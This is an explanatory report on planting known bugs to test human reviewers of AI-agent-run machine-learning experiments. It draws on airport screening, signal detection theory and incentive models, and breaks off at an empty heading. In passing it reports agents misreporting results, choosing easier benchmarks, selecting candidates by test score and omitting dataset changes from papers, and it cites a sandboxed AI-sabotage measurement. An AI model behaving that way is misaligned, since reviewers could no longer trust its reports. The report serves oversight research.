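# Planting known bugs to test human review of AI-run machine-learning experiments

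## What a bug-planting drill is and what reviewers of AI-run experiments look for

A bug-planting drill is a test of human reviewers. An organiser plants a flaw in an experiment, having written down beforehand what it is and where it will go, lets a reviewer examine the experiment, and then removes the flaw. Airports do something similar when their software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. These drills matter for machine learning because AI agents (programs built on large language models that carry out long tasks by themselves) now write the code for experiments, run them and draft the results, while people check the finished work. Most of what reviewers see is sound, and they rarely find out how many bad experiments they let through.

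Judging by the laboratories' own figures, there is a lot to check. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude accounted for over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. OpenAI advertised in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card does not mention this.

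No research group appears to have published a trial of bug planting in AI-run machine-learning research, so the case for or against it rests mostly on evidence from airport screening, forensic laboratories, phishing tests, peer review and ordinary code review. In this report, a planted bug is a flaw that the organiser introduces deliberately, and a real error is one that an agent or a person introduces without intending a test.

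### One experiment, from code to write-up

In a hypothetical team of ten reviewers, each person checks 20 experiments a month and spends 90 minutes on each. That takes each reviewer 30 hours and gives the team 200 reviews. If 5% of the experiments contain a real error serious enough to change the conclusion, the team receives ten of these a month, or one per reviewer on average. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates from any laboratory.

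In one of the 200 experiments, a researcher asks an agent whether a new training method makes a small language model better at spotting unsafe medical advice. The agent writes a script that divides a collection of labelled answers into a training set for teaching the model, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set of 1,000 answers. Nothing should use the test set until the end, because it stands in for data the model has never seen. The script trains 30 versions of the new method and logs the settings, scores and error messages from each run. The agent compiles the logs into a results table, in which the old method scores 81% on the test set and the new one 83.5%. It then writes six pages that present the new method as an improvement.

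The reviewer usually gets involved at this point. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that review after the fact was the most visible part of oversight among the developers they studied. The developers also exercised control earlier, by configuring agents before prompting them and by planning the work jointly, but they did little monitoring while the agent worked.

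By then, the error may be many steps back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed agent runs and placed the typical origin of the failure 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure surfaced, but an agent acted on it in only seven runs. A language model did the tracing, no human checked its labels, and the runs were question answering and programming, not machine-learning experiments. Still, the finding gives reviewers a reason to read the logs as well as the write-up.

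### Flaws that can overturn a result

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four flaws in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can go from a research question to a written paper without human help. They invented a task to make sure it was not in the underlying models' training data. In this task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, and the system must develop a method to predict whether a sequence is accepted.

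Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training. In the medical example, the collection might hold several rewordings of the same answer. A script that splits it line by line will put some rewordings in the training set and others in the test set, so the model gets credit for answers it memorized. Luo and his co-authors tested for leakage by flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that no method without leakage could be expected to score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system leaked test data into training. But five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs scored above the limit, three of them at 100%, after the system had cut down the supplied dataset or generated its own. The finished papers sometimes omitted this.

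A metric is misused when it does not measure what the experiment is meant to find out. If 800 of the 1,000 medical answers are safe, a model that calls everything safe gets 80%, so the old method's 81% is only one point better. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally defensible scores and used label noise to make one of them look worse. They found no sign that either system chose the score that made its results look better. The problem looked more like carelessness. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based score in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, and The AI Scientist v2 reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs.

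Badly chosen benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods) make a method look better, or more general, than it is. An agent could test the medical model on advice about colds and leave out drug interactions. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each of 20 datasets, it made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest group, compared with 18.0% when it could not see the scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. A reviewer who reads only the write-up would have trouble telling either habit from a careful choice.

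Reviewers also look for write-ups that report only the best of many runs. With 1,000 test answers and a true accuracy of 81%, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. If all 30 versions of the new method were exactly as good as the old one and their scores varied independently, the best would on average score about two standard deviations higher, near 83.5%. That would account for the entire reported improvement. In practice the lift would be smaller, since versions tested on the same answers tend to fail on the same ones, but readers would see no sign of it unless the write-up mentioned the other 29 versions.

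Luo and colleagues tested for this by showing each system's selection step five candidate experiments, then reversing the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 went from never picking that candidate to picking it 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory went from picking it 1% of the time to 10%.

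Those systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates should not be applied to current agents, though the kinds of flaw probably still occur. AI-written code also contains plainer errors. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who found misunderstood instructions, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases the hardest to diagnose, and code with such a bug can run without raising an error.

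The best evidence on newer agents comes from two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished conference submissions, along with six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented processors. The original authors graded one of the resulting papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, but their conclusions were a problem. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault on their own, and the researchers found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results to support a better story. Subordinate agents did misreport results five times, but the coordinating agent caught all five. In one project, an agent had to design a way to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals,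 none worked, and it wrote a paper arguing that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had raised much the same objection before submission, but among so many minor ones that the agent gave it no special weight.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, though a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. An unsupported conclusion is much harder to plant than a faulty data split because it isn't an error in a particular line of code. But a drill that planted only faulty data splits would not test whether reviewers catch unsupported conclusions. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, while a reviewer on the invented team has 90 minutes.

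### How often people miss a silent bug

The closest thing to direct evidence on human reviewers is a laboratory experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed automatic checks, with a comment that exposed the fault. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a bug the researchers had planted. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

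Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent bugs for which the study had a usable outcome. They left the other 43 in place, and for 34 of those they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not been idle. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required checks, and the researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
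|---|---|
| Did any further checking | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the bug | 35 |
| Recognised the bug from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two bugs in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of charges, and the planted bug made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose this bug, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

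Participants fixed 75% of the refund bugs but only 8% of those in another task, so the overall rate of 39% depends as much on which bugs the researchers picked as on the participants. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent bugs that came straight after a visible failure and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from only six people.

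The 39% figure should not be read as a forecast for research teams. The tasks took a few minutes and were mostly done by programmers of intermediate skill, whereas a machine-learning experiment has more places where a bug could be and a reviewer with more time. A third of the tasks contained a silent bug, compared with 5% of experiments on the invented team, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). On research teams too, a reviewer's confidence seems likely to be a poor guide to whether they have missed something.

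### Measuring a reviewer

The catch rate is the share of flaws that a reviewer finds. A reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by objecting to every experiment, so a drill must also count false alarms, which are reports of a serious flaw in an experiment that has none.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, turns the two rates into two separate traits. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells flawed from sound work. Criterion is how much suspicion it takes before the reviewer objects. In the standard version, z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1), and then:

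- sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A sensitivity of zero means guessing. A negative criterion means that the reviewer objects readily, a positive one that it takes a lot.

Luo and colleagues report numbers we can use to try this, although their reviewer was a language model and not a person. They gave it research projects, half with one of the four flaws and half without. Where natural examples were scarce, they in effect planted bugs. For data leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and altered the logs to match. The first two columns below are their results, and the last two are calculated from the formulas.

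| What the AI auditor examined | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only, all four flaws | 47.0% | 44.3% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Paper, logs and code, all four flaws | 78.3% | 30.0% | 1.31 | −0.13 |
| Paper, logs and code, bad benchmarks only | 87.0% | 42.0% | 1.33 | −0.46 |
| Paper, logs and code, misused metrics only | 76.0% | 29.0% | 1.26 | −0.08 |

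With the paper alone, the auditor was close to guessing. Adding logs and code raised its sensitivity but barely changed its criterion. In the last two rows, the auditor was about equally good at recognising bad benchmarks and misused metrics, but it objected to benchmarks much more readily, which produced both more catches and more false alarms. Catch rates alone would therefore make it seem better at judging benchmarks than metrics.

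False alarms can outnumber caught errors when serious errors are rare. Each month, a team with the second row's rates would catch about eight of its ten serious errors but would also object to 57 of its 190 sound experiments.

### The steps of a drill

In ordinary work, the hypothetical team knows how many errors it reports but not how many it misses. If it reports four in a month, it may have caught all of them or only four out of ten. Planting a known number of bugs lets the team calculate what fraction it catches, at least for the planted bugs.

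The organiser first chooses an experiment and a flaw. The medical experiment would do if someone has already checked it carefully, since an undetected real error would make the scoring unreliable. The organiser then edits the script so that some test answers also enter the training set, and reruns it so that the logs, results table and write-up all agree with the altered code. A mismatch would give the reviewer a clue that a real leak would not. Before anyone reviews the experiment, the organiser records the bug, the files it touched and what will count as a catch in a register, a restricted record of every planted bug.

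The reviewer then examines the experiment as usual and gives a verdict with reasons, which show whether the reviewer found the planted bug. An objection to the choice of metric, for example, does not count as a catch if the bug was a data leak. The drill can be run as live planting, where the altered experiment sits unmarked among the reviewer's ordinary work, or as a practice session, which is announced and uses copies of experiments.

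After the reviewer gives a verdict, the organiser reveals that the experiment contained a planted bug and shows where it was. In a careful drill, the organiser then immediately restores the original files, reruns anything that used the altered ones, and has a second person confirm that no trace of the bug remains.

Last, the organiser records the outcome, including how long the review took and any false alarms on sound experiments. Recording only "caught" or "missed" would hide where the review failed, and a reviewer who never opened the data split needs different help from one who saw the overlap and thought it was normal. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants produced evidence of the bug but failed to recognise it in five cases, and recognised it but failed to fix it in four more.

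## Three views on where to plant bugs, and whether to plant them at all

The organiser can slip bugs into the experiments that reviewers check every day, or put them in copies and set aside an afternoon for reviewing those. The team can also plant no bugs and spend the hours on real errors. Airports have long used both kinds of planting. The case for concentrating on real errors draws mostly on work by economists and by researchers who study how people oversee AI.

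### Live planting in ordinary work

The argument for live planting is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. During an announced test, an airport screener expects to see weapons and knows that someone will check the results. On an ordinary shift, the same screener may never see a bomb, so a supervisor who counts real finds cannot tell an alert screener from a bored one. Hidden tests let the supervisor measure the screener's performance and give the screener a reason to keep looking.

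The idea is decades older than the airport software. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient, but he did not report a result.

Threat image projection puts that suggestion into practice. The patent *Threat image projection system* describes routines that choose and schedule the false threats, project them, give the screener feedback and compile performance reports. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a version the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was using then. The software could merge a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, or insert among the real images a "ghost", which showed a whole bag that did not exist.

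The screener judges the image like any other. If they raise an alarm, the software reveals that the threat was false. If they miss it, the conveyor belt stops and a message on the screen tells them so. The software logs the response in both cases. In 2000 the FAA planned to download the logs every three months and load them into a database.

A screener who spots a false gun in the image of a real bag may stop looking, and the bag may also contain a real weapon. The screener therefore needs to look at the bag again after the software removes the false image. A ghost bag needs no second look because there is no real bag on the belt.

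The same problem arises with experiments. A reviewer who finds a planted leak in the medical experiment may stop there and never notice that the agent reported the best of 30 versions, so somebody still has to review the original. A careful organiser will have the experiment checked before planting anything, but that only means doing the same work earlier. The second look takes a glance at a screen at an airport, but could take most of another 90 minutes on the invented team.

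The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) claimed in *Threat Image Projection*, a page it had online in 2009, that the system's daily tests kept officers "focused and attentive", allowed the agency to evaluate individuals and helped it shape their training. Researchers in the field add that false threats make targets more common, which should counter the prevalence effect, and that they provide feedback that real threats almost never do. The TSA was describing its own programme, so its page is better evidence of the agency's aims than of the programme's results.

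In laboratory studies of vigilance, people watching for faint, brief signals miss more of them as time passes, with most of the decline in the first half hour. A 1977 FAA report pointed out that this finding came almost entirely from simple tasks. One early critic had noted that the decline never appeared in close simulations of radar and sonar search. Reviewing an experiment is much more complicated than watching for a signal, so a team should not assume that its reviewers lose attention after 30 minutes and need a planted bug to restore it. Reviewers might neglect an experiment for other reasons, such as a deadline or an agent whose last 30 experiments were fine, and live planting would detect that too.

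Planting bugs only works if the reviewer cannot tell them from real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists ways that screeners can recognise fake threats added to X-ray images. A weapon may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a bomb may seem to float at a 45-degree angle away from a laptop that is lying flat. Some software also checks that the threat fits the bag, because a large weapon in a purse would be an obvious fake. Similar signs can reveal a planted bug in an experiment, such as a file with a later date than the files around it or a few lines in a style that the agent never uses.

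However realistic it is, a planted bug also changes the experiment's files and results, and other people may use them before the organiser removes the bug. The false gun appears only on the screen and leaves the bag unchanged.

### Practice sessions on copies

Airports also train and test screeners away from the checkpoint. Training software such as X-Ray Tutor adapts to each screener, showing harder images as the person improves and more of the kinds they find difficult. This requires showing many images in a short time, which is hard to do during ordinary work.

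For the invented team, a session might consist of 20 short extracts from past experiments, ten of them with a planted bug, at ten minutes each. Each reviewer would face ten known bugs in under three and a half hours. In ordinary work, a reviewer on that team meets about one serious real error a month, and may not notice it. Reviewers in the session can also openly compare what made them suspicious, argue about whether a flaw would change the conclusion, and see how a colleague found something they missed. Nobody's results are at risk, because the organiser works on copies and can delete them afterwards.

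There is a theoretical reason to think that reviewers will need practice more as agents improve. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how people keep the skill to work without AI. In the model, a person gains skill by working on cases that the AI gets wrong and loses it on cases left to the AI. If φ is the rate of gain, γ the rate of loss and π the AI's failure rate, then the share of cases a person has to work on to stay at the same level is:

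h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Suppose φ is ten times γ. If the AI fails in 20% of cases, the person must work on a third of all cases. At a failure rate of 5% the share rises to two thirds, and at 1% it rises to 91%. The pattern holds even if checking correct output teaches something, as long as it teaches less than diagnosing a failure. In the paper's radiology example, a department that wants to preserve unaided reading skill would need its radiologists to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the machine.

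No research team will do 91% of its experiments by hand to keep its reviewers skilled. A practice session is an easier way to give them the same kind of experience, since the organiser can set the failure rate at 50% for an afternoon. This argument extends the model, and the ten-to-one ratio is invented, so the percentages are not estimates for reviewers.

*Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the Wharton School's AI-assisted summary of a discussion, says Prasanna Tambe mentioned a related measure, taking AI tools away from people now and then to keep their skills sharp. A practice session would be a natural place to try this with reviewers who normally have an AI assistant.

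Practice sessions show what reviewers can do but not what they usually do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an organisation's capacity to oversee AI research, which includes expertise, staff time and tools, from the oversight it actually achieves. It notes that cost or negligence can cause the oversight achieved to fall short of capacity. One measurement it proposes resembles a practice session. An organisation instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of its working environment, then counts how often its oversight catches the sabotage. The paper treats the result as a measure of capacity, because a controlled experiment "does not quite measure" the oversight achieved. Although the paper is about AI sabotage and whole oversight systems, the same limit applies to a reviewer at a practice session. The reviewer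 might catch nine out of ten leaks there but never open the data split during ordinary work.

Short extracts make this worse. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the largest group of failures came from people who did some checking but never examined the risk that mattered. A reviewer who is given only the data-splitting code doesn't have to work out which part of the experiment to examine. Whole experiments would be a fairer test, but at 90 minutes each, a reviewer could get through only two in an afternoon.

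### Concentrating on real errors

The main argument against planting bugs is that the same hours could be better spent in other ways. Catching a planted bug only returns the research to where it was before the bug was added, while catching a real error spares the team a false result. The people who proposed the alternatives below had their own reasons for doing so and are not necessarily opposed to planting bugs.

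One alternative is the random deep audit, in which a second person examines in detail a random selection of experiments that reviewers have already passed. The selection has to be random because an auditor who looks only at suspicious experiments will learn little about errors that raise no suspicion. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study conducted in scientific settings, names auditing after the fact as one of three key practices for overseeing AI agents, along with monitoring them in real time and steering them.

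Audits find the errors that agents really make, which planted bugs may not resemble. But they are a slow way to measure reviewers. Suppose the invented team catches four of its ten serious errors each month. If there are no false alarms, 196 experiments pass, and about 3% of them contain one of the six missed errors. An auditor who examines ten of these experiments a month will find no serious errors in almost three months out of four.

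Over a year, the auditor would find about four errors in 120 experiments. Scaled up to the 2,352 experiments that passed, that suggests about 78 missed errors. With 48 errors caught, the estimated catch rate is 38%. The true rate in this example is 40%, so the method works on average. But the auditor could easily find two or six errors by chance, which would change the estimate to 55% or 29%. The team would also learn almost nothing about individual reviewers, since each would have about 12 audited experiments a year, most likely with no missed errors among them. Planting ten bugs a month would give the team 120 known flaws to score over the same period, but it couldn't use them to estimate how common real errors are.

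Independent re-runs are another alternative, but what they catch depends on how independent they are. If someone runs the medical experiment's script again, the same test answers leak into training and the new method scores 83.5% again. If a second person or agent starts from the research question and writes new code, the leak probably won't recur, and the two scores will disagree. A fresh set of test answers would also expose a version that won by luck. But agreement between two agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second can go wrong in the same way as the first. When Kirgis and colleagues reran one of their projects with a different company's model, the rerun failed in similar ways.

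The third alternative is to keep better records of the errors that are found anyway. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as proposed code changes, analyses of experimental data and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each item, it would record whether and how a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were and when they were discovered. The company could then compare the share of defective work, and the time until discovery, across kinds of review.

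In the medical experiment, the entry might record that a reviewer passed the work after 90 minutes without running any code, and that a colleague found the leak three weeks later. One such entry proves little, but if most serious leaks had passed reviews in which nobody ran the code, the team would know to have reviewers run it.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has problems. They rate its feasibility as low to moderate and expect it to take more effort than any other oversight measurement they suggest to companies. People can disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis. Much work is also part human and part AI, so companies would need a way to label each part. The most serious problem is that the record contains only defects that somebody eventually finds. If the number of recorded defects falls, the agents may have improved, or the team may have stopped noticing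 defects. Planted bugs avoid this problem because the organiser knows about them from the start.

Real errors may be enough to improve inspection when people quickly find out which ones they missed. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* analysed ten months of records from people who inspected glass on a production line. After twelve weeks they began to get faster feedback on their performance, and the percentage of faults they missed fell by half. The study only compared results before and after the change, so something else may have contributed, but the result is encouraging because it comes from ordinary work. Research teams would struggle to provide such fast feedback, since a flaw in an analysis may take months to surface.

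### Paying people to look for rare errors

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that as AI makes fewer errors, it costs a firm more to motivate people to look for the ones that remain. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and it is a reason to doubt that people will keep reviewing everything carefully.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version, which makes the mechanism easy to follow. An AI makes an error with probability p. A person chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and more effort makes them more likely to correct the error if there is one. The employer cannot observe the effort, so it pays a bonus R whenever the final result is correct. In a simple case, the chance of correcting an error equals e and the effort costs the person ½e². Their expected payoff is then:

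R(1 − p + pe) − ½e²

The reviewer's best choice of effort is e = Rp, so an employer who wants an effort of 0.8 must offer a bonus of R = 0.8/p. Suppose this much effort costs the reviewer the equivalent of $32 in time and trouble. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases (p = 0.2), the bonus has to be $400 per experiment. At 5% it is $1,600, and at 1% it is $8,000. The bonus has to be this large because the reviewer collects it for nearly every experiment, whether or not they read it, and effort affects the payment only in the rare cases where the AI is wrong.

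More elaborate bonus schemes do not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on whether results are correct, the amount needed to sustain effort grows without limit as errors become rarer, though possibly more slowly than in this example.

The person in this model cares only about money and effort, and the employer cannot fine them. Salaried researchers also have reputations to protect, and most want their results to be true, so the dollar figures can't be used to estimate what a laboratory would have to pay. But the underlying point seems plausible even without the bonus, because careful reading rarely makes a visible difference if 19 experiments in 20 are sound. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also includes a model in which people try less as AI becomes more accurate, so working with a better AI can produce worse results.

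Drawing on Bastani and Cachon's work, Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, recommends that firms redesign jobs around judgment instead of constant monitoring, with people deciding whether to trust the AI on a given task. The recommendation appears in a summary partly written by AI, which adds that this is easier when an AI's strengths and weaknesses are predictable. In the Wharton discussion, Cachon described the skill as "knowing when to let AI take the task, and when to step in".

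In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from a study of fact-checking. The best policy they found was to automate cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people these predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of automation.

A research team could apply this by checking the data split for duplicates automatically and asking reviewers to focus on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. That would suit the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, which were weaker at drawing conclusions than at engineering. But sending reviewers only the cases that an agent marks as uncertain would work badly if its confidence were a poor guide to its errors. A team that did this would also need random audits.

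The economic argument can also support planting. Yin and colleagues' result applies to random spot checks when the employer rewards people for correct results. It holds because a spot check will usually find a correct result whether or not anyone read the experiment. They propose planting errors and paying people for catching them. An auditor could also try to avoid the problem by checking how a reviewer worked, for instance whether they opened the data split and compared the logs with the results table. Pay or praise would then depend on the reviewer's care as well as the outcome, but reviewers might learn to open files without reading them.

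### What the choice depends on

Realism matters most for live planting. If organisers can't make planted bugs resemble agents' mistakes, reviewers will learn to spot the tests, and their scores will measure little else. A practice session doesn't have to pass for ordinary work, and it can use real errors from past experiments. Audits don't use planted bugs, so the problem doesn't arise.

It is hard to choose a planting rate that measures ordinary attention. Planting a few bugs a year gives each reviewer too few chances to catch or miss one, but planting many means the work is no longer ordinary. Reviewers may also reasonably want to know that some of their experiments are tests, and knowing this may make them read more suspiciously. Announced sessions require no concealment, and an audit can be announced as long as nobody can predict which experiments it will cover.

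Reviewers get immediate feedback in live planting, and in a practice session the feedback can include a long discussion. Feedback from an audit may come weeks later, when the reviewer has forgotten the experiment, but it concerns a real mistake. Each option also takes reviewers away from other work, so a team that already has more experiments than it can check would need to know that an hour of drills prevents more errors than an hour of extra review.

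The risk that false results will spread before the reveal could be enough to rule out live planting, even for a team that finds the rest of the case convincing. A colleague could copy the false 83.5% into a slide, or an agent could use it to choose the next experiment. Restoring the original files would not correct the slide or the choice of experiment. Organisers can keep practice copies away from anyone who might build on them, and an audit adds no false results.

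## Whether catching planted bugs shows that reviewers catch real ones

A team that runs drills can count the planted bugs its reviewers miss, but it wants to know how many real errors they miss. The planted-bug count is a good guide only if both kinds of flaw are about equally hard to find. Planted bugs can be too easy because the organiser left a clue or chose a flaw that everybody checks for, or too hard because the organiser made them too obscure. The best evidence on whether performance on planted flaws predicts performance on real ones comes from airports, so it is only a rough guide to reviewing experiments.

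### Planting a single leak

Suppose the medical experiment starts from 10,000 labelled answers, with 8,000 for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. The old method trains on the 8,000. The new method adds 1,320 reworded copies of training answers, so that the model sees some of the advice phrased in two ways. This time the agent trains only one version of the new method. Both methods score 81% in the clean experiment, so the correct conclusion is that rewording did not help.

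The organiser changes one line so that the script draws the 1,320 answers from the whole collection instead of the training set. About 132 of the copies will then be reworded test answers with their labels attached. If the model gets all 132 of those right and 81% of the other 868, it scores about 835 out of 1,000, or 83.5%. The old method doesn't use the copies and stays at 81%, so the experiment appears to show an improvement.

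An organiser in a hurry might change only the results table, to 83.5%. But the log would still show a test score of 81%. If the organiser changed the log too, the validation score should also have risen, because about 132 validation answers would have leaked in the same way. The saved model would still score only 81% if the reviewer ran it, and the write-up might still contain a paragraph on why rewording made no difference. Any of these mismatches would reveal the bug.

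Rerunning the experiment with the changed line avoids them and also shows whether the bug matters. If the model memorises less than expected, the score might rise by only half a point and the conclusion would stand. A reviewer who let the bug pass would not have missed a serious flaw.

The agent's messages are harder to match to the planted bug. If reviewers can read how the agent planned the work, they may find a plan to draw the copies from the training set only. The organiser could get around this by changing the line partway through the agent's run and letting the agent continue, so that its later messages and write-up follow from the leaked result. The agent may then notice the leak and repair it, as the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did with nearly every technical fault. That would be annoying for the organiser but useful to know, since reviewers will rarely meet a bug that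 agents reliably repair.

The organiser can also adjust how hard the leak is to find. A search for exact duplicates would find copied test answers at once but would miss reworded ones. A reviewer would have to read the line of code that draws the copies, or search for answers with similar meanings, to catch those.

### Old errors, invented errors and generated errors

The easiest way to get realistic bugs is to replay errors that agents made in earlier experiments. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) instead had two language models add bugs to human-written programs, some of which were already faulty. They acknowledge that bugs models introduce by accident would be more realistic, but they considered it infeasible to collect enough of them without access to private code and better records of who wrote what. A laboratory that runs its own agents has the code and can keep those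 records.

Replaying old errors tests reviewers only on errors that somebody has already found. If reviewers never notice a certain kind of flaw, the team has no examples of it to replay, and its drills will make reviewers look better than they are.

Published errors have other problems. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) discusses collections of errors built from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work. Withdrawal notes often don't identify the exact error, and PubPeer critics are sometimes mistaken. One group that used both sources relied on human annotators to identify 91 errors in 83 papers.

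People can write bugs to fill the gaps in the record, including unsupported conclusions, which an organiser cannot create by changing a line of code. But this is slow, and the writer tends to choose mistakes that people think of. Granger and his co-authors cite research suggesting that models and human programmers make different kinds of mistake. Code from models tends to be simpler, for instance, but is more likely to contain unused parts or calls to things that don't exist.

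Language models can produce bugs in bulk. Xi and colleagues used two of them to insert 713 errors, each designed to invalidate one of a paper's main claims, into papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. But a model told to break something is in a different position from one that tries to get the work right and fails. Bugs planted by a model also need checking. Granger and colleagues checked automatically that their altered programs had valid syntax, which does not guarantee that the bugs were plausible. Xi and colleagues filtered out trivial edits, and they list clues that give the error away as one of the main difficulties in building such a collection.

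A sensible compromise would be to start from the team's own past errors, have people write the kinds that are missing, and use a model to adapt each one to new experiments. A person would then need to check every result. It would also help to avoid planting bugs in experiments with unresolved problems, since two flaws can hide each other. In a small trial by Granger and colleagues, a model repaired none of the C++ programs that contained both a human bug and a model-written one, though it repaired a fair number with only one kind.

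### How well airport scores carry over

Airports have compared scores on false threats with performance on real objects. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 1,199,838 projected images and 728 screeners. The software put false threats into 2.9% of bags.

The researchers first estimated how much of a screener's score was luck, since a screener who happens to get easy images will score higher than an equally good colleague who gets hard ones. They used reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. It is 0 if scores are pure chance and 1 if chance plays no part. To estimate it, they randomly split each screener's images into two halves and checked how closely the scores on the two halves agreed across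 screeners.

Screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 with about 100 images per person, as long as screeners on average caught fewer than 90% of the false threats. As catch rates rose, the differences between screeners shrank, so it took more images to tell them apart. The number needed for 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Over the whole period, a reliability of 0.8 took 214 images on average, and 0.9 took 481. By the usual convention, 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, but a score that has consequences for someone should reach at least 0.8.

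Buser and colleagues then compared these scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who caught more false images also caught more of the real items. Those with an image score one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise the average pass rate of 79% to about 85%.

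This is good evidence that the scores reflect detection ability, though it comes from a single airport. An earlier study that the researchers cite found a moderate correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. Covert tests use real objects, but the testers carrying them may not hide a bomb as a terrorist would. Research teams could in principle do better by comparing scores with real errors, which are common enough for some to come to light later.

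Screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items. A screener who catches 90% of the false images will probably catch less than 90% of real weapons. If the same is true of planted bugs, a team's catch rate on them overestimates the share of real bugs it catches.

One possible reason is that some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners judged that 24% of 600 projected images had visible defects and 26% showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying openly in a tray. About a third had at least one of these problems.

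A later experiment suggests that the defects have little effect on the overall catch rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same 600 images to 83 other screeners, with and without the false threat. Threats at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to catch, by about 6.5 percentage points. But only one image in six had this defect, so removing it would lower the overall catch rate by about one percentage point. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to catch, perhaps because a screener has to spot the threat before noticing that its position is impossible.

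The contents of the bag made a bigger difference. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out simple, uncluttered baggage, the catch rate fell by about ten points. An organiser should therefore worry at least as much about which experiments to alter as about file dates and coding style. A leak is much easier to find in a 60-line script than in a project with 40 files, but short, tidy experiments are tempting to use because they take little compute to rerun.

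Repetition can inflate scores too. The airport's two collections each held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether catch rates rose because screening improved or because people recognised the pictures. A research team might have only 20 bugs, and its reviewers talk to one another, so they may also come to recognise the bugs.

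### Scores for a team and scores for one person

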